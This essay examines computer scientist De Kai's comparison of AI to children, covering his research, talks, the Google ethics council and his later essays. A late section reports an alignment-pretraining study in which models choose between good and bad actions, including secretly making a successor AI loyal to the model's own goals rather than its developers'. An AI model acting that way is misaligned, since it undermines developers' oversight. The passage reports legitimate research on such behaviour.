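# Dekai Wu's talks and essays on AI as artificial children before Raising AI

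## Who De Kai is and what record remains of his talks

De Kai is a professor of computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and a pioneer of machine translation. Since at least 2018, he has told audiences that the AIs in their phones and feeds are "artificial children", meaning that they learn attitudes and behaviour from the people who use them. By July 2019 he had a book of that name on the way, which MIT Press published in June 2025 as *Raising AI*. His surname is Wu and he signs his research papers Dekai Wu, but professionally he goes by his given name alone, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI*, published when the book came out.

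### From web translation to AI ethics

According to his university page, De Kai joined HKUST in 1992, after a doctorate at Berkeley and a postdoctoral fellowship in Toronto. Three years later, according to HKUST, he opened the world's first public translation service on the web. It translated between Chinese and English, and its training data (the examples it learned from) were many years of bilingual transcripts of Hong Kong's Legislative Council. In 2011 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, named him one of its 17 founding fellows for "significant contributions to machine translation and the development of inversion-transduction grammar", a method he developed in the 1990s. He also holds a research post at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and is an independent director of The Future Society, an AI ethics think tank. More recently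 he founded an Empathetic AI Institute, according to the speakers' bureau Speakers Connect.

The fellowship is the strongest of these credentials because his peers awarded it and published their reason. The claim that his translator was the first on the web comes from his university and from De Kai himself, and other people have expanded it. On his profile at the events site Luma, he writes that his translator "spawned" those of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. In 2018 the Egyptian business site Startup Scene ME went further, calling him "the AI engineer behind Google Translate and Siri" in *How Can We Make AI Conscious?* The career history on his university page includes no job at Google or Apple. The Siri claim may come from the HKUST notice, which traces his doctoral research to the Unix Consultant, an early dialogue system, and lists Siri among the technologies that such systems led to. A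 biography published by Google (2019) credits him with work on the machine-learning foundations of translation and mentions no Google product. It seems safest to say that he developed some of the field's early methods, and that any direct line from his service to a particular commercial translator is unproven.

### Learning one language by relating it to another

De Kai's theory of how children learn to speak connects his engineering with his later comparison of AI to children. In the dotmagazine interview *Teaching AI to Learn* (2019), he asked readers to imagine children who grow up blindfolded and tied to a chair. He argued that a million spoken sentences would not teach them a language, because children learn by relating two representations, such as the words they hear and the scene they see. He thought researchers who studied English on its own had left out the second representation.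 His group supplied one by pairing English sentences with their Chinese translations, which took the place of what a child would see.

An ordinary grammar builds a sentence out of nested phrases. A transduction grammar formalizes the pairing by building two sentences at once, one in each language, out of the same nested phrases. Wu (1997), in *Stochastic Inversion Transduction Grammars and Bilingual Parsing of Parallel Corpora*, let phrases either keep their order in the second language or reverse it where they combine. One of his examples is "The Authority will be accountable to the Financial Secretary." The Chinese version is, word for word, "Authority will to Financial Secretary accountable". The only difference in order is that "be accountable" and "to the Financial Secretary" swap places.

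This small freedom covers almost every arrangement of a few phrases. Four phrases can stand in 24 orders, and keeping or swapping at different levels produces 22 of them. If the phrases are numbered 1 to 4 by their place in English, the two missing orders are 2-4-1-3 and 3-1-4-2. The grammar works by joining neighbours, so at least two phrases that are neighbours in English must also be neighbours in Chinese. Neither of these orders has such a pair, so the grammar can't make the first join. Wu called these orders "inside-out" and found no real example of them in his English and Chinese data.

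The grammar excludes far more orders for longer sequences. It allows 90 of the 120 orders of five phrases, and 8,558 of the 40,320 orders of eight. Wu wanted this restriction because it keeps the search for the best match between two sentences manageable. The time needed grows with the cube of each sentence's length, whereas the time for a less restricted search can grow exponentially. De Kai told dotmagazine that mathematics of this kind also explains why verbs in all human languages seem to take at most about four core arguments (the giver, the gift and the receiver are the three core arguments of "give"). The counts are compatible with that, since the grammar excludes very few orders of up to four phrases and many more beyond that, but this doesn't establish why languages are built this way.

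Wu also tested whether a second language can reveal structure that nobody has written into the program. He gave the program a grammar with no categories, such as noun or verb, and a dictionary learned automatically from bilingual text. He then ran it on about 2,000 sentence pairs, leaving out those with too many words missing from the dictionary. The program grouped the words of each pair into phrases, guided by which words translated which. In a random sample that he checked against manual groupings, 80% of the English phrases and 78% of the Chinese ones were correct. He attributed most of the errors to the dictionary, in which about 86% of the translations were accurate.

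Wu wrote that these grammars "remain inadequate as full-fledged translation models", and he did not expect the word-order result to hold for heavily inflected languages or those with free word order. HKUST's notice of the fellowship, by contrast, calls the same grammars the mathematical basis of most state-of-the-art translation systems of its day. Wu's group did later build translation systems with them, but the notice gives no evidence for "most".

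The 1997 work is weak support for a theory of childhood. Wu noted at the time that no cognitive studies bore directly on how people match phrases across languages. The experiment also uses a Chinese sentence in place of a visual scene, which makes the task easier because a human translator has already picked out what matters and put it into words. The experiment does show that a program can recover a fair amount of grammar from paired examples without a linguist's rules. A translation experiment cannot show whether systems pick up values from their users in a comparable way.

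### The "Oppenheimer moment" and Google's ethics council

In his TEDxKlagenfurt talk *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy*, De Kai (2025) said he had turned to the social effects of AI ten years earlier, in about 2015. He had worked on translation to help people understand others outside their own groups. He now saw techniques that he and his colleagues had pioneered being used in search engines and in recommender systems, which learn from each person's behaviour to choose what appears in their feed. He thought these uses were hardening divisions and spreading hatred of other groups. He called this an "Oppenheimer moment", after J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

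The date rests on his memory. The earliest dated sign of the worry is from May 2018, when Startup Scene ME's *10 Thought-Provoking Quotes from The Middle East's First Conscious Tech Summit* quoted him as "appalled" at what the AI he had been working on could turn into. His teaching changed later. The course list on his university page shows only programming, machine learning, language processing and similar subjects until 2019, and a course on AI ethics first appears in spring 2020. He may still have changed his mind privately in 2015. The Oppenheimer comparison was probably added later, since it is missing from the reports of the 2018 speech but appears in Klagenfurt and in the publicity for his interview on the Secure Talk Podcast.

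On 26 March 2019, between the speech and the ethics course, Google launched the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which included De Kai. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) describes plans for four meetings that year on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By 1 April, almost a thousand people had signed a letter against the council's makeup, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after the launch, according to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019).

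In *Fear and AI*, an excerpt from *Raising AI*, De Kai recalls that he served on Google's council without pay and that the controversy broke before it could start work. He blames the collapse on fear on every side, amplified by AI-driven social media, and complains that the press mistook an advisory group for an independent oversight board. Google's announcement supports his description of the council's role, which was to add outside perspectives to an internal system of governance. His account of the protest is less precise. He writes of thousands of Google employees, but the count on 1 April was lower and included outside academics and people from other companies. More may have signed in the following days. He discusses one contested member, while Reuters, following Vox, mentions two. He also offers no evidence in this passage that recommender systems, and not simply the appointment of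 James, produced the anger.

### What each kind of record can show

A recording is the best evidence of what De Kai told an audience. A transcript is nearly as good, but transcribers can mishear words. For example, the published text of the Klagenfurt talk refers to a "symbolized reflex bias", which is almost certainly the Semmelweis reflex, a tendency to reject new evidence because it contradicts existing beliefs.

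Journalists' reports are the main source for his speech at the Vested Summit, a technology conference in the Egyptian resort of El Gouna. The fullest is *Looking Back on the Beginnings of Egypt's Tech Conscious Movement* by Andrew Rowan, another speaker at the summit, who wrote it the following month and quoted De Kai at length. Rowan and the staff writers of Startup Scene ME both report that he compared current AI unfavourably with a three-year-old, but their quotations differ slightly, so they are good evidence for the sense of what he said and weaker evidence for his exact words. The staff writers also credit him with coining the term "artificial children", but the two reports establish only that he was using it in May 2018.

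De Kai explains his reasoning at more length in interviews, though the questions and editing limit what they cover. He had the most control over the essay he published in 2023 and over the book. However, the book describes 2019 in support of an argument he finished several years later, and it cannot show how he presented the idea to an audience in 2018.

Blurbs by organisers and speaker bureaus are the weakest evidence for his views, because they mostly describe the man. The Harry Walker Agency advertises his talks on several subjects without dating them. Many of these biographies also descend from one text. The technology festival CogX's biography shares whole sentences with dotmagazine's and with an earlier one in Startup Scene ME's *9 "Conscious Tech" Speakers You Can't Miss at Egypt's Vested Summit*, so their agreement about his achievements is not independent evidence. The biographies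 are more useful for dating the book. Neither Startup Scene ME's from 2018 nor Google's from March 2019 mentions one, but dotmagazine's from July 2019 calls him the author of the forthcoming *Artificial Children*. He may have begun it earlier, since a short biography can leave out a book in progress.

Some of the talks also have to be dated from other sources. Reports from El Gouna give the days but not the year. Startup Bahrain's preview, *Vested Summit, the World’s First Conscious Tech Event* (2018), gives 9 to 12 May 2018, and Disrupt Africa's *Vested Summit conscious tech event set for Egypt* (2018) gives the same days. De Kai told dotmagazine in July 2019 that he had "recently" spoken at TEDxOakland, which suggests that year or late 2018. For a talk in Mexico, the organiser TEDxSanMigueldeAllende published a biography that mentions both his campaign for masks against Covid and the forthcoming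 *Artificial Children*. The biography therefore dates from 2020 or later and before June 2025, and the talk probably does too. The video description, which survives in Lifeboat Foundation's *The biggest fear with AI is fear itself*, adds a one-sentence summary but no date. Georgetown University's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer De Kai speaks at Georgetown* (2025) gives a firm date for his appearance there after the book came out.

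| Date | Talk or text | Source and kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 May 2018 | Opening speech at the Vested Summit, El Gouna | Reports with quotations, by Rowan and Startup Scene ME |
| Late 2018 or first half of 2019 (inferred) | "Why AI is impossible without mindfulness", TEDxOakland | Recorded talk; dotmagazine for the approximate date |
| July 2019 | "Teaching AI to Learn" | Interview in dotmagazine |
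| 2019 or later (inferred) | Appearance at CogX | Biography only, from CogX |
| 2023 | Essay by De Kai | His own text |
| Between 2020 and June 2025 (inferred) | "The biggest fear with AI is fear itself", TEDxSanMigueldeAllende | Recorded talk; biography from TEDxSanMigueldeAllende |
| 3 June 2025 | *Raising AI* | Book; release date from South China Morning Post |
| 2025 | "How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy", TEDxKlagenfurt | Transcript of the talk by De Kai |
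| 15 October 2025 | Talk at Georgetown University | Event notice from Georgetown University |

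## What he told audiences between 2018 and 2024

### The speech in El Gouna

In his opening speech at the Vested Summit in May 2018, De Kai said that AI was nowhere near as capable as a three-year-old, but that people should start raising it properly. The summit drew about 300 people, most of them Egyptian founders, developers and investors.

In Rowan's account, De Kai began by claiming that AIs already take part in society. He called them "weak AI", his term for systems that do tasks without deep understanding, but also "influential learning imitative members of society". He contrasted them with older machines, which don't learn. A washing machine works the same way whoever owns it, but how a learning system turns out depends on its surroundings, which gave him a reason to talk about upbringing.

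He then told the audience that they all had a phone, a tablet or a computer, and said "welcome to parenthood because those are AIs and you are raising them". He said that nobody had chosen this role and that the AI had "sneaked up and adopted you" at a time when people were waiting longer to have children. The AI, he said, was learning culture from the environment its users provided and from the jobs they gave it.

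AIs also influence people. In Rowan's paraphrase, they contribute more to human culture than most humans do, because they decide which ideas to promote, which attitudes to reward and which memes to spread. Rowan gives no example, but a recommender system fits the description. If people linger over angry posts, the system learns to show them more. Writers notice which posts get read and write angrier ones, and the system learns from those too.

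Finally, De Kai said that AIs, robots and drones were becoming exponentially cheaper. He feared that people would arm themselves with these machines before anyone had given them morals, ethics or values. Rowan calls this an "evolutionary risk". De Kai ended by asking his listeners whether they were raising their AIs as a good parent would.

The claim that AIs imitate the people around them was already well supported by 2018. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within about a day it was repeating other users' racist remarks. The claim that each phone owner is a parent is much weaker. A phone's keyboard may adapt to one person, but the system that ranks a feed learns from millions of people at once. The company that runs it also chooses its objective function, the numerical goal that training pushes it to maximise. One user's good behaviour barely changes the system.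 The comparison works better for users as a group, but a crowd of strangers lacks a parent's authority and can't easily agree on what to teach.

The argument also doesn't fully connect phones to drones. A drone doesn't pick its targets by studying what people click on, so a badly raised feed doesn't directly produce a badly raised weapon. The argument needs the further premise that the culture AIs spread affects the people who build and launch drones. Rowan's wording suggests that De Kai had something like this in mind, since it has human culture taking up the weapons. On that reading, what AIs do to people is at least as dangerous as what people teach AIs.

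De Kai also told the audience that they were AI themselves. Startup Scene ME quotes his reason: "Everyone of us was produced by humans, and have intelligence." This is partly a play on the word "artificial", which people normally use for things that somebody designed, and parents don't design how their children think. Children are made by humans, though, so the remark does answer the objection that nothing made by humans could be raised. It doesn't show that training a machine resembles raising a child in any other respect.

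### Other people who compared AI to children

De Kai may have coined the term "artificial children", as Startup Scene ME reported, but the comparison behind it was already in use. Aeon's *Raising Good Robots*, an essay available by April 2017, likened creating robots capable of moral reasoning to parenting. It argued that imposing human morality on intelligent machines would probably be counterproductive and even unethical, and that the real problem was whether humans could share the world with a new kind of moral creature.

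On 8 February 2018, three months before De Kai's speech at El Gouna, the designer Jennifer Kumura gave a seven-minute talk called *Parenting a mind* at a conference of the Interaction Design Association. In her abstract, she carries the comparison through birth, growth and maturity, then asks what designers might learn about themselves as parents. In a Quartz essay signed only "Lila", the author described AI as many toddlers with "no parent at home". The essay probably also came out before De Kai's speech, since she expected a European law on automated decisions to come into force later that year.

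These writers disagree about who the parent is. Kumura gave the role to designers. The Quartz essay called for an "electronic village", in which companies would share their training data more widely, systems would have to explain their decisions, and simulations would help systems foresee how their actions affect others. De Kai gave the role to anyone with a phone. This was the more distinctive part of what he said in El Gouna, and probably the part that worked best on stage, because it made everyone in the room responsible.

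It also makes his version harder to defend than the one Croeser and Eckersley worked out the following spring. Their paper, *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), treated the people who develop AI as its parents. They pointed out that even a simple classifier that learns nothing after its release can have an upbringing in this sense, because learning continues indirectly through the system's development. Developers do have much of a parent's power, since they choose what a system learns from and can correct or replace it. Croeser and Eckersley wanted developers to expect training data to be as flawed as the world it came from, and to be especially careful with data from places they didn't understand.

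Croeser and Eckersley also asked what a good parent does, a question De Kai had left open in El Gouna. Some parents rely on punishments and rewards. Others try to protect the child, and to protect other people from the child, while leaving it room to become someone different from themselves. Croeser and Eckersley thought a parent of the second kind might one day have to reconsider switching off a disobedient AI, though they considered this a remote prospect. The advice to raise an AI well can therefore support opposite policies, depending on the theory of parenting behind it.

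In March 2019 they wrote that there was "almost no literature" on the possibility that AI would be dangerous because humans failed at parenting it. If they were right, the idea had little influence on academic research in the ten months after De Kai's speech.

### Conscious technology and mindful machines

De Kai gave a talk called "Why AI is impossible without mindfulness" at TEDxOakland in late 2018 or the first half of 2019. The title suggests mindfulness as a remedy for the problem that a child who only imitates its parents will also copy their faults. The published description, a short blurb reproduced by the booking bureau All American Speakers, contains the questions of whether a machine can be mindful and what that would mean, but no answer to either.

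Software commonly called AI was already in wide use, so "impossible" in the title makes sense only if De Kai meant something more demanding, presumably strong AI, his name for systems with human-level understanding. He has since used "artificial mindfulness" for an AI's ability to notice and reflect on its own thinking. Notes for a much later interview with him on the podcast The AI Download contrast "mindful" AIs with "just predictive" ones. A purely predictive system gives whichever answer its training has made most likely, while a mindful one, in De Kai's later sense, would also examine how it reached that answer and might notice a prejudice it had picked up from its users. He may have explained it this way in Oakland, but the blurb gives no evidence that he did.

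In El Gouna at about that time, Wu said he was appalled that AI could turn into "something non-conscious". When Startup Scene ME asked him afterwards how engineers could make artificial children as conscious and accountable as people, he said his research looked for stronger ways for machines to be aware of their surroundings and "the contacts and what it means". "Contacts" is almost certainly a mishearing of "contexts". He seems to have been talking about a machine that understands its situation, which is a more modest goal than building one that has inner experience or reflects on its own thoughts.

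Other people at the summit used "conscious" differently. The organisers called any technology conscious if it tried to solve a real-world problem. Radwa Soliman, a data engineer at Affectiva, said making AI conscious meant making the data conscious, by which she meant that the people who supplied it should know how engineers would use it. Her version is the easiest to check, since a company can show what, if anything, it told them. Checking De Kai's would require a test of whether a machine understands its context, and he didn't offer one in the answer Startup Scene ME printed.

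In the same answer he described artificial children as future colleagues. He said automation would take over the "grunt work" and AIs were becoming much stronger at reasoning and imagination, so people should think of creative work as something they could do with their artificial children. This picture is more cheerful than the one with the drones.

### Fear, weapons and growing up

The talk in San Miguel de Allende, "The biggest fear with AI is fear itself", had a different emphasis. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, De Kai said he had "just" given a TED talk arguing that people should worry less about AI overlords, or robots like the one in the film *Ex Machina*, than about fear itself. The interview appeared shortly before he spoke at the CogX festival in London on 12–14 September 2023. Because the argument matches the title, he very likely meant the talk in Mexico, which would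 place it in or shortly before the summer of 2023.

In the interview, De Kai argued that AI amplifies human fear, and so produces polarisation, hatred and paranoia and upsets the checks and balances that restrain them. He also argued that AI puts weapons of mass destruction within the reach of individuals. Until now, in his account, nation states have controlled such weapons, and humanity has survived by outrunning the destructive technology it invents. If criminals, terrorists and disgruntled people can all have them, he asked, what are the chances that none of them will "hit the launch button out of fear"?

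In De Kai's argument, cheap weapons increase the number of people who could launch, and fear increases the chance that each of them will. The expected number of launches is the product of the two. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each person who could launch has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, independently of everyone else. If only the leaders of nine nuclear states could launch, the chance of any launch that year would be about one in a hundred million. With ten million people it would be about 1%, and with eight billion about 99.97%.

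The argument depends heavily on the claim about access, and De Kai offered no evidence for it in the interview. Advice from an AI doesn't give a would-be attacker materials, equipment or a place to work. The term "weapons of mass destruction" also covers a wide range of things, and a fleet of drones could kill a great many people without threatening the survival of the species. His claim that the technology spreads more easily than earlier weapons did is more convincing, since anyone can copy software.

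De Kai had been making parts of this case for years. He had already talked about cheap drones in his El Gouna speech. On 1 April 2019, during his brief membership of Google's ethics council, he gave an interview that the South China Morning Post published as *People need to wake up to dangers of AI*. He warned that people would soon be able to produce fleets of armed AI drones easily, and he called it "wishful thinking" to hope that AI could be controlled the way governments control uranium. He therefore argued that the priority was to change human culture, saying, "We need to grow up as a species."

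He also objected in that interview to the phrase "fourth industrial revolution". Earlier revolutions had automated human muscle, he said, while AI replaces human thoughts and opinions, which made it "the first" of its kind. He thought schools were preparing people badly for it because they separated the sciences from the humanities. As a result, engineers often failed to think about the human consequences of their work, and humanities graduates often couldn't see what the technology made possible.

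In 2023 he told The Innovator that humanity had "one shot to grow up" or it might become another failed experiment. In El Gouna he had described AIs as immature and humans as their parents, but here humanity is the child. The two ideas are compatible, since immature parents may well raise dangerous children, but De Kai didn't connect them in the interview or call AIs children. He may have done so on stage in Mexico. The summary in Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the video description mentions only AI amplifying fear into an existential threat, but it is short and may have omitted the comparison. He didn't simply replace one idea with the other between 2018 and 2023, because he was already calling on humanity to grow up three months before dotmagazine announced *Artificial Children* as his forthcoming book.

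By 2023 his remedies had become more concrete. He wanted companies to bring responsibility for AI into their top management and to spend part of each AI investment on listing its possible unintended consequences. He also wanted them to publish the list alongside their privacy policies and to be liable for negligence if they didn't look for such consequences. On regulation, he said the United States was avoiding the difficult questions, the European Union was governing at the expense of faster innovation, and China was holding companies liable with less bureaucracy. To ease the rivalry between them, his university and Tsinghua University in Beijing were planning a summit that December with participants from Europe and the United States.

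Wu, who had worked on translation between languages, also proposed "cultural translation", in which AI would help people with the hard mental work of seeing how others frame an issue. He hoped AI could help plan a universal basic income and enforce competition law, as part of a move away from winner-takes-all economics.

These measures fit the first half of his argument better than the second. A published list of unintended consequences might well restrain a company whose product spreads fear, but it would do little to stop a person who intends to cause harm. Cultural change has a similar limit. If one person among billions can cause a disaster with a single launch, making the average person wiser and less fearful helps only so far, because the outcome depends on the few people the change doesn't reach. Taken at face value, his reasoning about the launch button is a stronger case for restricting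 access to weapons, but in 2019 he had called a version of that idea wishful thinking.

### The lectures on offer in December 2024

Wu's profile at the All American Speakers bureau lists five lecture topics: the future of AI, fear itself, "algorithmic censorship", artificial mindfulness and artificial creativity. None of the descriptions mentions children or parenting. The bureau last updated the profile on 17 December 2024, six months before the book came out.

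The lecture on algorithmic censorship keeps some of the substance of the El Gouna speech under other names. It concerns the AIs that choose the few hundred things a person sees in feeds and search results each day, and so also the billions the person never sees. In 2018 De Kai had described much the same power as the ability to decide which ideas to promote. But the El Gouna speech cast listeners as parents responsible for what the AI learned, while the audience for this lecture would hear that AIs were manipulating them in ways they couldn't detect. Both can be true of the same feed, though people who can't see what an AI is doing are poorly placed to raise it.

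His tone on creativity had also cooled. In 2018 he had invited people to create things together with their artificial children. According to the 2024 description, generative tools fool users into thinking that they are truly creative. The description of the talk on the future of AI says that "AI" currently stands for "artificial idiocy", but that the real thing will be small and smart and will come very soon. The mindfulness lecture, "Why We Need Artificial Mindfulness", had a milder title than the Oakland talk, and its description presents it as a guide to making AI a safer and more effective tool.

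The list shows what All American Speakers thought it could sell. The bureau represents the people who book speakers and warns that a listing doesn't imply a speaker's endorsement, so De Kai may not have approved the selection. He also gave talks that left little public trace. His undated profile on Luma mentions the bank UBS and the data company Dun & Bradstreet among a single year's talks and media appearances. He hadn't dropped the idea of AI as artificial children, since the organisers in San Miguel de Allende mentioned his forthcoming book, *Artificial Children*, when they introduced him. After the book was published as *Raising AI*, the Harry Walker Agency listed a talk of the same name first, with "our artificial children" in the description, and kept the lectures on censorship, mindfulness and creativity below it.

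## What he said in print in 2019 and 2023

In two printed texts, De Kai gave reasoning that is missing from the reports of his talks. In his July 2019 interview with dotmagazine, he explained why he thought AIs would take their values from ordinary people. In a December 2023 essay for The New York Times, he asked which human values AIs ought to have.

### "We, all of us, are the training data"

The interviewer asked what the state of AI meant for how people deal with Alexa and Siri. De Kai answered that older AI systems followed rules, but current ones learn, so "there's not a lot of places you can hardcode ethical rules". He compared trying to do so to unscrewing a person's head and soldering the rules in. He said that as AIs became more aware, they would learn their morals and values from people, as children do. "We, all of us, are the training data", he concluded, and each person therefore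 needed to raise AIs far better than before. Mindplex Magazine later used the phrase as the title of its review of his 2025 book, *We are the training data*.

He was right that nobody can write a moral rule into a neural network as a line of code, because the network consists of millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts together. But a developer can apply ordinary rules to the network's output. A video site can keep a banned clip out of every feed, whatever its recommender system has learned, and a chatbot's operator can block an answer before the user sees it.

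A system without built-in rules also won't necessarily get its values from the public, because its developer can teach it. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a language model first learns from text, and that a later stage of reinforcement learning teaches it, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some answers over others, much as parents praise and correct a child. De Kai gave his interview more than three years before ChatGPT made this kind of post-training widely known, so the omission was easier to make then.

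How much one person's conduct affects an AI depends on the system. A recommender system learns from its own user, so someone who stops watching angry videos will probably get fewer of them. De Kai's advice makes sense there, at least for that person's own feed.

A language model learns from a common pool of text. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that the largest models now use tens of trillions of words. Even in a smaller pool of 15 trillion words, a person who wrote a million, or about ten novels, would supply one word in 15 million. Few people write that much, and the developer may leave out what they write.

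### How text changes a model's conduct

A small share of a model's training text can still affect its behavior if that text is directly about the behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

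The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not in the other 1,503.

| What the model read | Bad choices in covered scenarios | Bad choices in other scenarios |
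|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read only ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model that had read good examples. The model that had read bad examples also behaved better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

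These results support De Kai's view that AIs learn how to behave from what they read, but give less support to his advice to individuals. The added 1% came to about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main stage of training, roughly what 5,000 people would produce if each wrote a million words. Other language models wrote this text to the researchers' specifications. The effect of the bad examples also shows that raising an AI well takes more than keeping bad examples away from it. The percentages may not hold for larger models, or for systems that act in the world instead of choosing between two written answers.

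De Kai's "us" also includes people who disagree with one another. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues took survey questions whose majority answers differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built 11 training sets, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and used them to train three language models with five sequences of methods.

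On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples reflected one group's opinions, a model would side with that group more than 70% of the time. The size of the exaggeration depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the model or the pair of groups. Reasoning before answering generally reduced the exaggeration. On questions outside the training, the models still moved towards the larger group, but less strongly.

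A minority among the "parents" may therefore have less than proportional influence, and how much less depends partly on the developer's methods. The choice of examples matters too. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces most of a model's values after post-training to the example answers it learns from first. Later training on widely used sets of preferred and rejected answers changed those values little, because both kinds of answer expressed similar values. Such training could change them if the preferred and rejected answers differed more in the values they expressed.

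### Fifteen million words and "the square"

De Kai also compared AI with children to argue that it was learning inefficiently. He told dotmagazine that commercial AIs were trained on "many trillions of words", while a child has more or less mastered its mother tongue by the age of four, after hearing about 15 million. He said AIs were using "the square" of the data and computation they would need if they were truly intelligent.

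His figure for children is reasonable. According to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. At those rates, a child would hear about 5 to 48 million words by the age of four. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total by age 13 at under 100 million.

The square of 15 million is 225 trillion, which is 15 million times what the child hears. Publicity for the Secure Talk Podcast repeats this ratio in its description of his book, with the claim that current AI needs "15 million times more data than human children". But 225 trillion words is several times more than the largest language models use today, and far more than "many trillions" would normally mean. The result of squaring also depends on the unit, so the phrase makes sense only as a figurative way of saying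 "far too much". If words are counted in thousands, the child hears 15,000 units, and the square of that is 225 million units, or only 225 billion words.

Even "many trillions" was too high for the best-known language models of the time. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) lists about 3.5 billion training tokens for Google's BERT (2018) and 8 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Both figures are a few hundred times what De Kai's child hears. He may have been thinking of commercial systems whose data was not public.

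Training on trillions of tokens later became normal. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using 12.5 trillion, equivalent to more than 15 trillion under other models' ways of dividing up text. That is about a million times the child's 15 million words. De Kai overstated the gap, but it is very large, and researchers are still trying to close it. The BabyLM contest, in which entrants train models on restricted amounts of text, reached its fourth edition in 2026, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

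Frank's study offers a possible explanation for part of the gap. He used vocabulary checklists that parents filled in repeatedly for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to a power. A power of 1 would mean that every word the child hears counts equally, so doubling the child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of the power ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, so each word heard counts for much more as the child gets older.

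He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found no such acceleration. The models' powers clustered around 1. This is good evidence that children and these models learn words differently, although it doesn't establish why. Children's brains mature, and children use the language they already know to work out new words.

The comparison also leaves out much of what a child learns from. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, stresses that children use all their senses and actively explore. De Kai had made a similar point in the same interview with his example of the blindfolded child, so by his own theory, 15 million words are only part of the child's training data. *Baby Scale* (2026) fits this view. In it, models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar, but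 did less well on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. The missing senses can't be the whole explanation, because synthetic text, like the transcripts, leaves out what a child could see and touch.

### What became of the three-year-old

De Kai had said in El Gouna in 2018 that AI was nowhere near as capable as a three-year-old. In the interview, he said translation and dialogue systems made "hilarious mistakes that three-year-olds would laugh at". He thought companies were picking easy problems and throwing exponentially more data and computation at them. He estimated that 99.9% of the capital going into AI paid for applications of existing weak AI, and that a tiny fraction of it would be enough to solve the problems of strong AI. Still, he thought machines weren't far from being aware of what they were saying.

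The comparison is now badly out of date for language. Models in 2026 translate fluently, write software and prove new theorems, and developers built them largely by the method De Kai had criticised. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete and the computation used in training have both grown exponentially since 2019.

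The comparison held up longer for vision. *BabyVision* (2026) is a 388-question test of visual skills that children have with little help from language, such as following a line through a tangle. In January 2026 the best model scored 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults. The Decoder reported that in a smaller comparison it was the only model to beat the three-year-olds, but it was still well behind the six-year-olds. By November, *ResVision* (2026) reported a score of about 81% for Kimi-K3, an openly available model, with a new method of resizing and inspecting images.

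Better methods contributed to this progress, along with more data and computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. De Kai was right that better methods were worth looking for, but the new ones mostly improved systems that still learn from enormous amounts of text. They didn't produce a system that learns from as little as a child does. His claim that a little money would have solved strong AI remains untested, and he gave the interviewer no plan or budget for it.

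### "Alignment ... to what kind of human objectives?"

De Kai wrote his 2023 essay after OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and took him back within days. Many people saw the episode as a fight over whether to develop AI quickly or slow down for safety. In the essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Should A.I. accelerate?*, De Kai called "speed versus safety" a red herring because it leaves out what kind of AI people are speeding up or slowing down.

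As an example from his own career, he contrasted translation systems, which he thought hardly anyone would argue against, with the feeds and search engines that use many of the same techniques. By December 2023, five months after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, he had written that "the Oppenheimer moment is real".

He wanted to slow the deployment of systems that worsen political instability, such as those that queue one conspiracy theory after another. He wanted faster work on systems that reduce polarisation, and on how an AI should act when human goals conflict. One of his projects checked facts and also rephrased information to reduce readers' implicit biases.

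Slowing deployment but not research makes sense if good and bad products share the same techniques. The rephrasing project is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay. De Kai complains that AIs manipulate people's unconscious, but a system that rewords the news to change readers' biases is also meant to influence them in ways they may not notice, and somebody has to decide which biases it should reduce.

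Wu asked how anyone could align AI with the goals of all humanity when OpenAI's own leaders couldn't agree among themselves. He listed goals on which people have never agreed, including individual liberty versus the collective good and free speech versus safety from harmful speech.

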